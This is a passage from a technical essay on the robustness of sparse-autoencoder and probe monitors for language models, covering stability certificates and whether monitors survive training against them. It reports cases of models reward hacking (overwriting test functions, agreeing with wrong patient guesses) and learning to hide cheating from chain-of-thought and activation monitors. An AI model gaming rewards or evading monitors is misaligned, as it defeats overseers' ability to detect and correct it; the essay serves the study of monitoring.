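The proof uses two facts about the difference $h = \hat z - z_0$. First, the reconstructions from $\hat z$ and $z_0$ both lie within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so $\|Dh\|_2$ is at most $2\epsilon$. Second, the L1 norm of $\hat z$ is no larger than that of $z_0$, so $h$ has at least as much total weight on the truly active latents as outside them. Such a vector behaves almost like a sparse one, so RIP prevents the dictionary from shrinking it much. A small $Dh$ therefore implies a small $h$.

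Any two activations within $\epsilon$ of the same $Dz_0$ must then have recovered codes within $2C\epsilon$ of each other. If $z_0$ is only approximately sparse, the bound still holds with an added term proportional to the total size of the entries beyond the $k$ largest, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. No other method could do fundamentally better, because even someone who knew in advance which latents were active would make an error of about $\epsilon$ in their values.

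*The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (Candès, 2008) later simplified the condition to $\eta_{2k} < \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.414. The order is $2k$ because two codes with $k$ active latents each can differ in up to $2k$ places. The toy dictionary, with $\eta_2 = 0.8$, fails this condition even for a single active latent. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (Cai, Wang and Xu) proved that $\eta_k < 0.307$ is also enough. It also gave a dictionary with $\eta_k = (k-1)/(2k-1)$, just under one half, for which some $k$-sparse codes cannot be recovered, so the 0.307 bound cannot be raised much.

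Random dictionaries satisfy such conditions for surprisingly dense codes. If the dictionary's entries are independent normal variables, Candès, Romberg and Tao's condition holds with overwhelming probability for $k$ up to a constant times $n/\log(m/n)$, where $n$ is the number of entries in an activation and $m$ the number of atoms. Guarantees based on coherence allow far fewer active latents. One that Candès and colleagues cite covers at most $(1/\mu + 1)/4$, which is 16 for activations with 4,096 entries and a coherence $\mu$ of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$.

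A monitor's designer can compute the dictionary's coherence, but the guarantee it gives is weak. The restricted isometry property (RIP) would give a strong one, but the designer has no way to compute it. A trained SAE also need not resemble a random dictionary, since its atoms follow the correlations in the data. The classical theorem further assumes that the activation has a true sparse code, which nobody can verify for a language model.

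### The encoder gap

Sulam and colleagues avoid assuming a true code. They use a quantity that anyone can compute from the activation and the dictionary, which Nishant Mehta and Alexander Gray had introduced in 2013. Give each atom a slack of

$$\lambda - |\langle D_i,\ x - D\varphi(x)\rangle|.$$

Active atoms have a slack of zero. For an inactive atom, the slack is how much its inner product with the unexplained part must grow before the atom can become active. The encoder gap $\tau_s(x)$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest slack, so all but $s$ atoms have a slack of at least $\tau_s(x)$.

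For the activation $(3, 0)$ in the toy example, the slacks are 0, 1 and 0.4, which gives $\tau_1 = 0.4$ and $\tau_2 = 1$. If the activation moves to $(3, 0.5)$, the Lasso code is still $(2, 0, 0)$, but the unexplained part becomes $(1, 0.5)$. Its inner product with "passwords" is exactly 1, so that atom has zero slack and $\tau_1 = 0$. Any further push upwards, however small, activates the atom. Two activations with the same code can therefore have very different protection.

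Given a positive gap, the stability lemma of Sulam and colleagues is short. Let $v$ be any change to the activation with length at most $\nu$. If $\tau_s(x) > 2\nu$, then

$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x + v)\|_2 \le \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1 - \eta_s}}.$$

The proof has three steps. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the code.

1. **The reconstruction moves by at most $\nu$.** The Lasso minimises a convex function. Comparing its optimality conditions at $x$ and at $x + v$ gives $\|D\Delta\|_2^2 \le \langle v, D\Delta\rangle$, which is at most $\nu\,\|D\Delta\|_2$. Dividing by $\|D\Delta\|_2$ gives the claim.
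2. **Atoms with enough slack stay inactive.** The activation moves by at most $\nu$ and the reconstruction by at most $\nu$, so the unexplained part moves by at most $2\nu$. Since every atom has length one, no inner product changes by more than that, and an atom with a slack above $2\nu$ cannot become active.
3. **The change in the code is sparse.** Both codes use only the same $s$ atoms, so $\Delta$ has at most $s$ non-zero entries. RIP then gives $(1 - \eta_s)\|\Delta\|_2^2 \le \|D\Delta\|_2^2 \le \nu^2$, and taking square roots finishes the proof.

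The second step requires a larger gap than necessary. The unexplained part of a Lasso code is the projection of the activation onto the convex set of vectors whose inner product with every atom is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them, so the unexplained part moves by at most $\nu$, and a gap above $\nu$ would suffice. For the activation $(3, 0)$, the published lemma guarantees that "recipes" and "passwords" stay off for changes below 0.2, and the sharper argument raises this to 0.4. The smallest change that actually activates either is 0.5.

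### From a stable code to a stable alarm

A classifier on the code can now inherit the guarantee. Let it have one weight vector $W_j$ for each class and choose the class with the highest score $\langle W_j, \varphi(x)\rangle$. Sulam and colleagues prove that no change of length at most $\nu$ alters its answer, as long as

$$\nu \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}{2},\ \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{1 - \eta_s}}{c}\right\}.$$

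The margin $\rho$ is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. The constant $c$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, and it limits how fast the margin can shrink as the code moves. The right-hand side is the certified radius for this activation.

Suppose $\tau_s = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.3$, $\eta_s = 0.19$ and $c = 1$. The encoder gap allows changes up to $0.2/2 = 0.1$, and the margin allows changes up to $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.81} = 0.27$. The certified radius is the smaller number, 0.1, so a more confident classifier would not raise it. If the gap were 0.6, it would allow changes up to 0.3, and the margin would limit the certified radius to 0.27.

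For a dictionary monitor with a single score, $\rho$ is the distance of that score from the alarm threshold and $c$ is the length of the weight vector. A monitor on one latent has $c = 1$. For example, if a monitor on "invoices" has a threshold of 1 and the latent is 2 on the activation $(3, 0)$, the margin $\rho$ is 1.

The certificate holds for any $s$, and the best $s$ is a compromise. A larger $s$ widens the gap by exempting the atoms closest to becoming active, but it also raises $\eta_s$. With $s = 1$, the toy monitor has a gap of 0.4 and $\eta_1 = 0$, so the certified radius is 0.2. With $s = 2$, the gap is 1 and $\eta_2 = 0.8$, so the radius is the smaller of 0.5 and $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. The smallest change that brings the latent down to its threshold has length 1, so even the better certificate covers less than half of that distance.

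Sulam and colleagues replace $\eta_s$ with the Babel function $\mu_{(s-1)}$ to make the radius computable. This replacement can only shrink the radius, so the certificate remains valid.

Stability can also work against a monitor, because the theorem's guarantee applies whether the alarm is on or off. If a model can move from harmless to harmful behaviour with a change smaller than the certified radius, an alarm that was off is guaranteed to stay off. The certificate therefore helps only if the unwanted behaviour starts from activations that already trigger the alarm and leaving that region requires a large change.

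### Tests of the certificate and the price of a larger gap

Sulam and colleagues first tested their bound on synthetic data designed to suit it. Their dictionary had 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054, close to the minimum possible for a dictionary of that size, about 0.041. They combined a few atoms at random to make each sample, scaled it to length one, and labelled it by applying a random linear classifier to its Lasso code. They then discarded samples with a margin below 0.05. Because the labels came from the classifier itself, it made no errors on unaltered samples. Attacks below the certified radius changed none of the labels, as the theorem requires, and the bound was somewhat loose.

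At a coherence of 0.054, the guarantee weakens quickly as more atoms become active. With 15 active atoms, $\eta_{15}$ is at most $14 \times 0.054 = 0.756$, so the code can move at most about twice as far as the activation. With 20, the coherence bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The Babel function, which the experiments used, can extend the guarantee to somewhat more active atoms.

When the classes overlap, some samples have margins too small to certify. Sulam and colleagues then choose a margin that, say, 75% of the validation samples reach with the correct label. Accuracy is guaranteed to stay at or above 75% under any change smaller than the smallest certified radius at that margin. A monitor's operator could guarantee a minimum recall in the same way.

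The second test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Sulam and colleagues trained a dictionary of 256 atoms together with a classifier and measured certified accuracy on 200 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. The result was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer.

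Smoothing works for any classifier, but it requires a separate smoothed model for each noise level and many runs per input. Its certificate also holds only with high probability (here with a failure rate of 0.01%). The sparse coding certificate is deterministic, takes little computation and does not change the classifier.

The MNIST result carries over to SAEs less readily than it may seem. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 256 atoms has fewer atoms than dimensions, and its atoms could all be at right angles to one another. The training loss included a term that pushed them toward this arrangement. The Rakuten detector's SAE has eight times as many atoms as dimensions, so its atoms cannot all be at right angles, and such a term could achieve much less.

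A designer can widen the encoder gap by raising $\lambda$, but only up to a point. No slack can exceed $\lambda$, so the certified radius is never larger than $\lambda/2$. The two MNIST models used $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, which capped their radii at 0.1 and 0.15 for inputs of length at most one. The model with the larger $\lambda$ had larger certified radii overall.

Raising $\lambda$ also makes the code poorer. In the toy example, raising it from 1 to 2 doubles the gap for the activation $(3, 0)$ from 0.4 to 0.8, but halves the "invoices" latent from 2 to 1, which is exactly the monitor's threshold. At $\lambda = 3$ every latent is zero. This happens for any activation once $\lambda$ reaches the activation's length, because its inner product with an atom of length one cannot exceed that length. Under this theorem, the certified radius for a nonzero code can therefore never exceed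 half the activation's length.

The certificate also covers only activations that someone has checked. Sulam and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a classifier's worst-case error on its training sample and on new data from the same source. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, the bound scales with $\sqrt{(d+1)p/m}$ for $p$ atoms in $d$ dimensions and $m$ labelled examples. With the dimensions of the Rakuten SAE, $(d+1)p$ is about 134 million, so the bound would be too loose to be useful with any realistic number of labelled examples. The bound also assumes that new activations come from the same distribution as the training sample, and further training of the model can break that assumption.

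### Encoders that work in a single pass

All the guarantees so far apply to codes that solve an optimisation problem. Sulam and colleagues approximated the solution with 25 iterations during training, but solved the problem exactly when they used the classifier, because the encoder gap is defined by the conditions at the optimum. An ordinary SAE neither iterates towards the solution nor solves the problem exactly. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that a ReLU encoder resembles an iterative Lasso solver without the iterations. Vompa's variant, IHT-SAE, adds some iterations, each correcting the code using the part of the input not yet reconstructed.

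But a ReLU encoder can have its own certificate. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) generalises the earlier theorem to any encoder whose output changes at a bounded rate near a given input while some set of latents stays at zero. One of its lemmas covers a single ReLU layer, which has the same form as the encoder of a ReLU SAE.

For such a layer, the distance of an inactive latent $i$ from becoming active is

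$$\frac{|\langle w_i, x\rangle + b_i|}{\|w_i\|_2},$$

where $w_i$ is its encoder vector and $b_i$ its bias. The smallest such distance over a chosen set of inactive latents is the radius within which all of them stay at zero. Inside that radius, the code moves at most $l$ times as far as the activation. The factor $l$ is the largest amount by which the encoder vectors of the remaining latents, taken together as a matrix, can stretch any vector.

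In the first toy calculation, the one-pass encoder turned $(3, 0.5)$ into $(2, 0, 1.2)$. The "recipes" latent is 0.5 away from becoming active. The other two encoder vectors overlap by 0.6, so $l = \sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.26$. The logistic regression with weights $(-0.5, 0, 2)$ gave this code a score of 0.4. With an alarm threshold of 0 and a weight vector of length 2.06, the alarm stays on for changes up to $0.4/(2.06 \times 1.26) \approx 0.15$. The exact distance to the threshold is 0.23.

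The designer can again choose which inactive latents to protect. Protecting a latent that is almost active would make the radius tiny, so it is better to treat it as active and accept a slightly larger $l$. On ordinary networks in typical settings, counting only the latents that can become active made the stretching factor two to three times smaller than a bound on the whole network. Muthukumar and Sulam tested the resulting certificates on networks with two hidden layers, using MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When training pushed the weight vectors towards right angles with each other, their certificates were the best of three methods on MNIST and among the best on SVHN. When it did not, a competing method did better.

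Coherence matters much less for the stability of a ReLU encoder than for the Lasso. Suppose 64 encoder vectors of length one overlap pairwise by at most 0.1. Then $l$ is at most $\sqrt{1 + 63 \times 0.1}$, or about 2.7. The corresponding bound for the Lasso requires $63 \times 0.1$ to be below 1, so it does not apply here. This is because the Lasso chooses among possible explanations of an activation, whereas a ReLU encoder computes its code in a single pass without comparing them. When atoms overlap, several explanations are nearly equivalent, and a small change in the activation can switch the Lasso from one to another.

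That makes the single pass more stable but not more accurate. For example, an encoder that always returned zeros would be perfectly stable. In Cui and colleagues' example, interference cancels a feature in a ReLU encoder of exactly this type. A certificate for that encoder would guarantee only that the monitor keeps missing the feature under small changes.

The ReLU lemma also doesn't extend directly to the other common SAEs. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2, a value of 2.01 and an encoder vector of length one, it can fall to zero when the SAE's input changes by just over 0.01. With TopK, a small change can switch off the last latent selected if another nearly ties with it. A certificate for these encoders would also have to account for how close the active latents are to switching off, at least those the classifier uses.

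Vompa's analysis offers a more optimistic route, which replaces the worst case with a high probability. It concerns reading a feature's strength through the inner product of the activation with the feature's atom, and asks how many dimensions this needs to keep interference from $k$ active features small. A guarantee for all combinations of $k$ features at once needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with $k^2$. For one fixed combination and a random dictionary of $m$ atoms, without noise,

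$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

dimensions are enough to keep every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, except with probability $\delta$. With 32,768 atoms, 32 active features of strength at most 1, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula asks for 4,018 dimensions. An activation with 4,096 entries would do.

Optimisation pressure undermines this guarantee because its probability is calculated for a dictionary drawn independently of the features' strengths. A process that adapts to a fixed dictionary can favour combinations of features whose overlaps add up to a large error. In a random dictionary of this size, the 32 atoms that overlap most with a given atom have an average overlap of about 0.056. Activating all of them at full strength, with signs chosen to push that feature's reading in the same direction, would shift it by about 1.8,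 more than enough to cancel a feature of strength 1. A real model may be unable to produce such a combination while doing anything useful, but the Vompa bound does not rule it out.

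## The view that a monitor survives if training does not optimise against it

Optimisation can exploit a fixed dictionary only if the monitor's output influences training. Some researchers therefore focus more on how developers use a monitor than on how it is built. If training never depends on the monitor's output, nothing pushes the model towards the monitor's blind spots, and even a dictionary without any guarantee may work well enough.

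### Four uses of a monitor

A developer can watch the monitor's alarms without changing training, use the monitor to choose between finished runs, discard flagged samples before each update, or add the monitor's score to the reward. We can compare how much pressure each use puts on the model to hide from the monitor by counting how many bits of information about the monitor it can pass on to the final model, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

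| Use | What the monitor's output decides | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | Nothing in training | 0 bits |
| Choosing between 16 finished runs | Which run to keep | 4 bits in total |
| Discarding flagged samples | Which samples enter an update | 1 bit per sample |
| Adding the score to the reward | How each update pushes | 1 bit per sample with a threshold, more with a graded score |

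Choosing one run out of 16 conveys at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, which limits how much the choice can favour a model that evades the monitor. Suppose one run in 1,000 produces a model that misbehaves without triggering the monitor. A batch of 16 runs contains such a model at most 1.6% of the time, so even a rule that always picked it would select one no more often than that. In general, choosing among $2^b$ runs multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $2^b$.

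Training has no comparably low limit. The coding experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) drew 256 samples per step for 400 steps, or 102,400 samples per run. A yes-or-no alarm on each sample could convey up to 102,400 bits in total. Most of these would be redundant because the same flaw recurs, but a limit of $2^{102400}$ is too high to rule anything out.

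A comment on the online essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a simple model of selection between runs. A company trains new models until one passes the monitor. In the example, 60% of models are well behaved, 38% misbehave and get caught, and 2% misbehave undetected. A model that passes is then well behaved with probability $0.60/0.62$, or about 97%, and has about a 3% chance of being one that misbehaves undetected. The test leaves the ratio of well-behaved models to undetected misbehaving ones at 30 to 1, but training against the monitor could change that ratio. The essay's author replied that a real model misbehaves on some occasions and not on others, so a division into good and bad models is too coarse. The calculation also assumes that the company retrains in the same way each time. If it adjusts its methods after every failure, more information about the monitor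 reaches the training process.

Discarding and rewarding have the same ceiling per sample when the alarm is yes-or-no, so the count of bits does not separate them. They differ in what they do to a flagged sample. Many reinforcement learning methods for language models draw several answers to one prompt, then make each answer more or less likely according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Take four answers, with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0 for failing:

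| Answer | Reward | Push without a monitor | Push when flagged samples are discarded | Push with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 3 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | −2.25 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Cheating, flagged | 3 | +0.75 | none | −1.5 |
| Cheating, missed | 3 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.5 |

Discarding a flagged answer has the same effect as giving it exactly the average reward. Penalising it makes the model less likely to produce that answer, but also reinforces the cheat the monitor missed more strongly. A graded penalty affects honest answers too, because two honest answers with different monitor scores now earn different rewards, and training favours the one with the lower score. Discarding ignores score differences below the threshold, so it doesn't create this preference.

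### Why keep the monitor out of the objective

Passing a monitor is good evidence that a model behaves well only if the monitor would have flagged it for misbehaving. Suppose one model in five misbehaves, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. A model that passes then misbehaves with probability $0.01/0.77$, or 1.3%. If training against the monitor cuts its detection rate to 10%, the probability rises to $0.18/0.94$, or 19%. A pass looks the same to the developer in both cases, but in the second it barely lowers the probability of misbehaviour from the original 20%.

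This is why many safety researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only for testing, as a teacher keeps exam questions out of the practice material. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, on this worry: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

The best-known experiment on the question is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. It concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more capable model as it trained on coding tasks. Two kinds of cheating had spread to nearly all the tasks, and both were easy to identify afterwards with a text search. The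 monitor caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

They then made the monitor part of the reward. With a little training the agent improved, but with more it kept cheating while its written reasoning looked harmless.

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat weaker or more expensive model, instead of putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. A company that doesn't want users to read raw reasoning can show them a summary by another model. In principle, a developer could train against the monitor for the early gains and stop before the model learns to hide its cheating, but this requires a reliable measure of cheating that does not depend on the monitor. The experiment had such a measure because only simple, checkable cheats counted in its tasks, but most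 real training does not.

The same study also used the monitor to reject answers from an agent that had not been trained against it, allowing up to 32 attempts per task. Midway through training, this agent often failed to produce any answer that the monitor accepted. Rejection also lets some cheating through. If 10% of answers cheat and the monitor catches 95% of those, about 0.6% of the accepted answers still cheat, all in ways that the monitor misses.

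Baker and colleagues compare written reasoning with activations, which helps in judging how far these results carry over to activations. Text has roughly the same meaning in every model, so one language model can read another's reasoning without special training. Activations differ between models, so a monitor has to learn each model's representation separately. However, written reasoning is a narrow part of the computation and can leave things out. Activations contain the whole computation, although a monitor usually reads only a few layers and tokens.

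Two further differences affect how easily a model can hide. First, a model can often do simple work without writing it down, but all its work requires activations, though it may use ones that the monitor doesn't read. Second, a reward for harmless-looking reasoning acts directly on the words, whereas a reward based on an activation monitor changes the activations only indirectly. Reinforcement learning still adjusts the probabilities of words, and the activations shift because they depend on the same weights. The OpenAI result is therefore a reason for caution about activation monitors, but it doesn't show how quickly they fail.

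### Using alarms to repair the training environment

Alarms can also help developers find the bugs that let a model earn reward by cheating. In the training run that Baker and colleagues monitored, OpenAI used flagged samples to decide which tasks to investigate, and it patched the bugs behind the two widespread cheats. The rate of each cheat then fell quickly. The monitor had flagged one of the two cheats before staff noticed it.

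A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposes a stricter version for a detector that reads activations. Developers plot the detector's alarm rate during training. When the rate rises, they stop training and find the tasks the model was working on, especially any it had suddenly begun to solve. They read the model's answers, fix any loophole they find wherever it occurs, return the model to a point before the rise and resume training. The commenter argues that a model could then learn to cheat undetectably only by chance, because nothing in training rewards it for avoiding the detector.

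Closing a loophole removes the reward even for cheating that the monitor misses, which a penalty from the monitor cannot do. In the earlier example, hidden cheating earned 7 points more than honest work, because the cheating gained 10 points and hiding it lost 3. Once the developers close the loophole, the 10 points disappear and hidden cheating earns 3 points less than honest work.

Even without such training, some pressure to evade the monitor remains. Baker and colleagues point out that developers patch only what the monitor flags. Suppose 100 tasks are faulty and the monitor flags cheating in 90 of them. After those are fixed, the other ten still reward cheating that the monitor does not recognise. Repeated rounds of repair could leave a model whose only remaining cheats are ones the monitor misses. OpenAI had found no evidence of this effect. It should also be much weaker than the effect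 of a reward based on the monitor's scores, since it depends on a few human decisions about tasks and never compares those scores on individual samples.

### The case for training on internal signals

Keeping the monitor out of training also means that developers can't use it to improve the model's behaviour. They often want behaviour that is hard to specify from the outside, such as honesty, and a signal from inside the model may capture it better than any test of the output. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that an accurate probe can supply a reward without becoming much less reliable. For example, if an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 samples as reward hacking, nearly all of the other 16 are honest and hardly any have fooled the probe. Reinforcement learning amplifies differences that already exist among the samples, so it should strengthen honesty far faster than concealment.

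The argument works best when honest attempts usually succeed. Suppose 16 of the 32 samples cheat and the probe catches 95% of them, so it misses 0.8 on average. If all 16 honest attempts earn the reward, missed cheats make up 5% of the rewarded samples. If only 20% of honest attempts succeed, 3.2 honest samples earn the reward, and the share of missed cheats rises to 20%. The balance also shifts as training proceeds, because missed cheats are the only cheats left once open cheating has gone.

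The essay acknowledges that the set-up matters and ranks several by risk. Letting gradients flow through the probe into the model is the riskiest, because training can then adjust the activations directly. Using the probe's score as a reward is safer, and computing that score on a frozen copy of the model is safer still. The safest design would keep what the model believes separate from what it learns to value, but this would be hard to build into a language model.

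Someone can support research on interpretability-in-the-loop training without supporting its use now. Steven Byrnes has long advocated studying such training, but he agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that the human brain does something similar, since a person can feel rewarded merely by believing that a distant friend is happy.

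Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes the broadest case for training with interpretability. Its guiding principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. If the data reward a concept, blocking that concept will eventually fail, but offering the model an acceptable alternative may work. The essay says, for example, that removing an SAE latent's direction from the weight updates does not stop the model from learning the concept, because the model finds another way to express it. Goodfire gives no experiment for this claim, but it suggests that suppressing a behaviour through a single latent may not work.

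The essay suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the tests remain an independent check. Training would use fast tools such as SAEs, and testing would use slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. An SAE monitor would then no longer count as independent evidence, because SAEs had been used in training. Goodfire also concedes that its tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training that makes one tool less reliable could affect others. Wong and colleagues found a similar effect with text monitors, where a model trained against one language-model judge also became harder for three other judges to catch.

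### Rewarding a model for correcting its hallucinations

Goodfire's main evidence is a project on hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with apparent confidence. Checking for them normally takes a strong model with web search, which is too expensive to use as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemma 3 12B to imitate that check, using Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on answers to detailed factual questions.

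The method has four steps:

1. One probe marks each factual claim in the answer, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
2. When the second probe fires, the model considers the claim in a separate context and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Another pair of probes grades the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The grade, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, becomes the reward.
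4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for 360 steps.

The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. Only a change in the text can change the reward, so the trained model cannot evade the probes just by changing its own activations. It could still find wording that fools them.

The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and another 13 came directly from the corrections and retractions. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting these into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to help choose the best.

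Much of the gain was possible without reinforcement learning. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the effect of the insertions alone at 24.9 points for the original model.

Using the probes to compute the reward cost about \$3,800 over the first 300 steps, while Gemini with web search would have cost about \$344,000.

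Prasad and colleagues ran several checks on whether the signal stayed valid. The grading probes chose successful corrections and retractions at essentially the same rate on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that training had not distorted the features behind them, though this comparison used a single training run. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not learned to reduce errors by claiming less. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores moved by at most one point, and the tenth, a test of general knowledge, fell by two. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

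Goodfire concludes that training changed the model's behaviour much more easily than its representations. The result supports the frozen copy as a safeguard, at least for this amount of training. It is weaker evidence that a monitor keeps working when training optimises against it directly, because the reward never depended on the trained model's activations. The probes that detect false claims were not part of the reward. They found 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of what they flagged was in fact hallucinated. The Gemini pipeline that labelled the training data was also used for the evaluation, although Goodfire checked its labels by hand. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might still defeat the safeguard.

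### Penalties against screening

The benchmark by Wong and colleagues tests the less protected case, in which the probe reads the activations of the model being trained. It trains Qwen3-4B on three tasks, each with a loophole. The model can pass a coding problem by overwriting the function that tests the code. When answering a patient, it can earn half marks by agreeing with the patient's wrong guess. It can raise the score of a short biography by adding facts, whether or not they are true. Each experiment used ten runs.

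The two kinds of monitor were a probe trained on data from outside the task and a language-model judge that read the answers. When either monitor simply lowered the reward for flagged answers to the coding problems, most runs still ended in cheating, and the model learned to evade both kinds.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels, which left no systematic flaw to exploit. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

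The rewards explain why even an imperfect monitor can work if its errors are random. Code that runs earns 0.5 and passing the tests adds 3. Take a penalty of 3, a monitor that is right 90% of the time, and an honest success rate of 35%. The expected rewards are

$$\text{cheating: } 0.5 + 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest work: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest work earns more reward than cheating when the monitor's accuracy is above 82.5%, and less when it is below. A simulated monitor's accuracy stays fixed, but a real monitor's may start above this threshold and fall below it during training, as the model produces more of the cheats that the monitor misses.

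Wong and colleagues then compared screening, which discards flagged answers, with two kinds of penalty. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, and a thresholded penalty is the same for every flagged answer. Stronger signals suppressed cheating more often but also led to more evasion of the probe. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into producing mostly wrong answers.

With probes, screening completely prevented the drift in the model's activations that penalties had caused. Some runs still cheated in ways that the probe had missed from the start, as one would expect if screening removes the pressure to avoid triggering the probe but leaves the reward for cheats it misses. Screening brought no benefit with the language-model judge.

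Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening rather than penalties when the monitor is a probe. An earlier version of the benchmark, with three runs per setting, had favoured penalties. The recommendation changed partly because the definition of success changed. A penalty may stop more cheating in the current run but make the probe less useful afterwards.

They also found that easier problems help. Without any monitor, every run cheated when the starting success rate was 20%, but only 60% did when it was 49%. Under the earlier assumption of 16 cheats among 32 samples and a probe that catches 95% of the cheats, raising honest success from 20% to 49% cuts missed cheats from 20% to 9% of the rewarded samples.

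Combining these lessons worked well in the medical task. With a lower alarm threshold, easier questions and screening, the probe reduced the cheating rate by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by about one point. In the biography task, a stronger judge with a lower threshold cut cheating by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. Screening cannot make up for a monitor that misses most of the behaviour, and this probe caught only about 30% of the false biographies that appeared as the cheating spread, compared with 68% of those in its training data.

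### Which of these monitors used an SAE

None of the three main studies used SAE latents. OpenAI's monitor was a prompted language model that read text. Goodfire's "features" are the outputs of attention probes on raw activations, and the reward-hacking benchmark used probes of the same general kind. The results therefore apply to an SAE-based monitor only by analogy.

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses latents in reinforcement learning for another purpose, to decide which tokens in a solution deserve credit. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checker marks each final answer right or wrong. A frozen SAE encodes the activation at every token, and the method measures how closely each token's code resembles codes in the correct solutions and in the incorrect ones. The token's score is the first similarity minus the second, multiplied by a factor that shrinks when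 nearly all the solutions are right or nearly all are wrong. With two correct solutions out of eight, the factor is 0.5, so a token with an average similarity of 0.7 to the correct solutions and 0.5 to the incorrect ones scores $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Training adds a normalised version of this score to the usual reward signal.

Across three models, the method raised average accuracy by up to 6.6% on mathematics benchmarks and 5.6% on coding benchmarks. These results show that latents can carry a useful training signal, but they provide little evidence about evasion, because no latent represented a behaviour that the model had a reason to hide. The model gained by making its codes resemble those of correct solutions, and the checker still graded the answer independently.

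*IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the reward function that a trained model appears to follow, then uses a TopK SAE to break each reward into contributions from individual latents. A person can inspect these contributions for signs of reward hacking, such as a high reward for a superficial feature of the text. The method also includes several ways to mitigate reward hacking by retraining the model, all of which target the latents linked to it.

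Of the work described here, *IR$^3$* comes closest to training a model against an SAE monitor for misbehaviour. But its latents describe the reconstructed reward function, so none of these studies shows how well an SAE monitor that reads the trained model's own activations works when training directly optimises against it. Two of the safeguards from the main studies should also help such a monitor, because they don't depend on what the monitor reads. Screening removes the direct training pressure against the monitor, and reading activations from a frozen copy means the trained model gains nothing by rearranging its own. The frozen copy also lets the SAE keep reading activations from the same weights it learned from. However, the developer must run a second model, and the monitor sees only what the trained model's text reveals to the copy.

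## Whether trained dictionaries meet the theorem's conditions

The stability theorems of sparse coding apply only if small groups of atoms don't overlap too much, only a few latents are active at once, and the encoder solves an optimisation problem for each activation. Ordinary SAE training optimises for accurate reconstruction from a limited number of latents, not for well-separated atoms, so the resulting dictionary may contain atoms that nearly coincide.

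### What two nearly identical atoms do to the guarantee

The restricted isometry property (RIP), which limits how much a dictionary can change the length of a sparse code, is easiest to check for codes with two active latents. Take two atoms of length one with inner product $c$. If their latents change by $a$ and $b$, the squared length of the change in the activation is

$$a^2 + b^2 + 2abc.$$

When $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, this ranges from $1 - |c|$ to $1 + |c|$. The RIP constant of order 2 is therefore the largest $|c|$ over all pairs of atoms, which is the mutual coherence. Constants of higher order are at least as large, because they also cover codes with two active latents.

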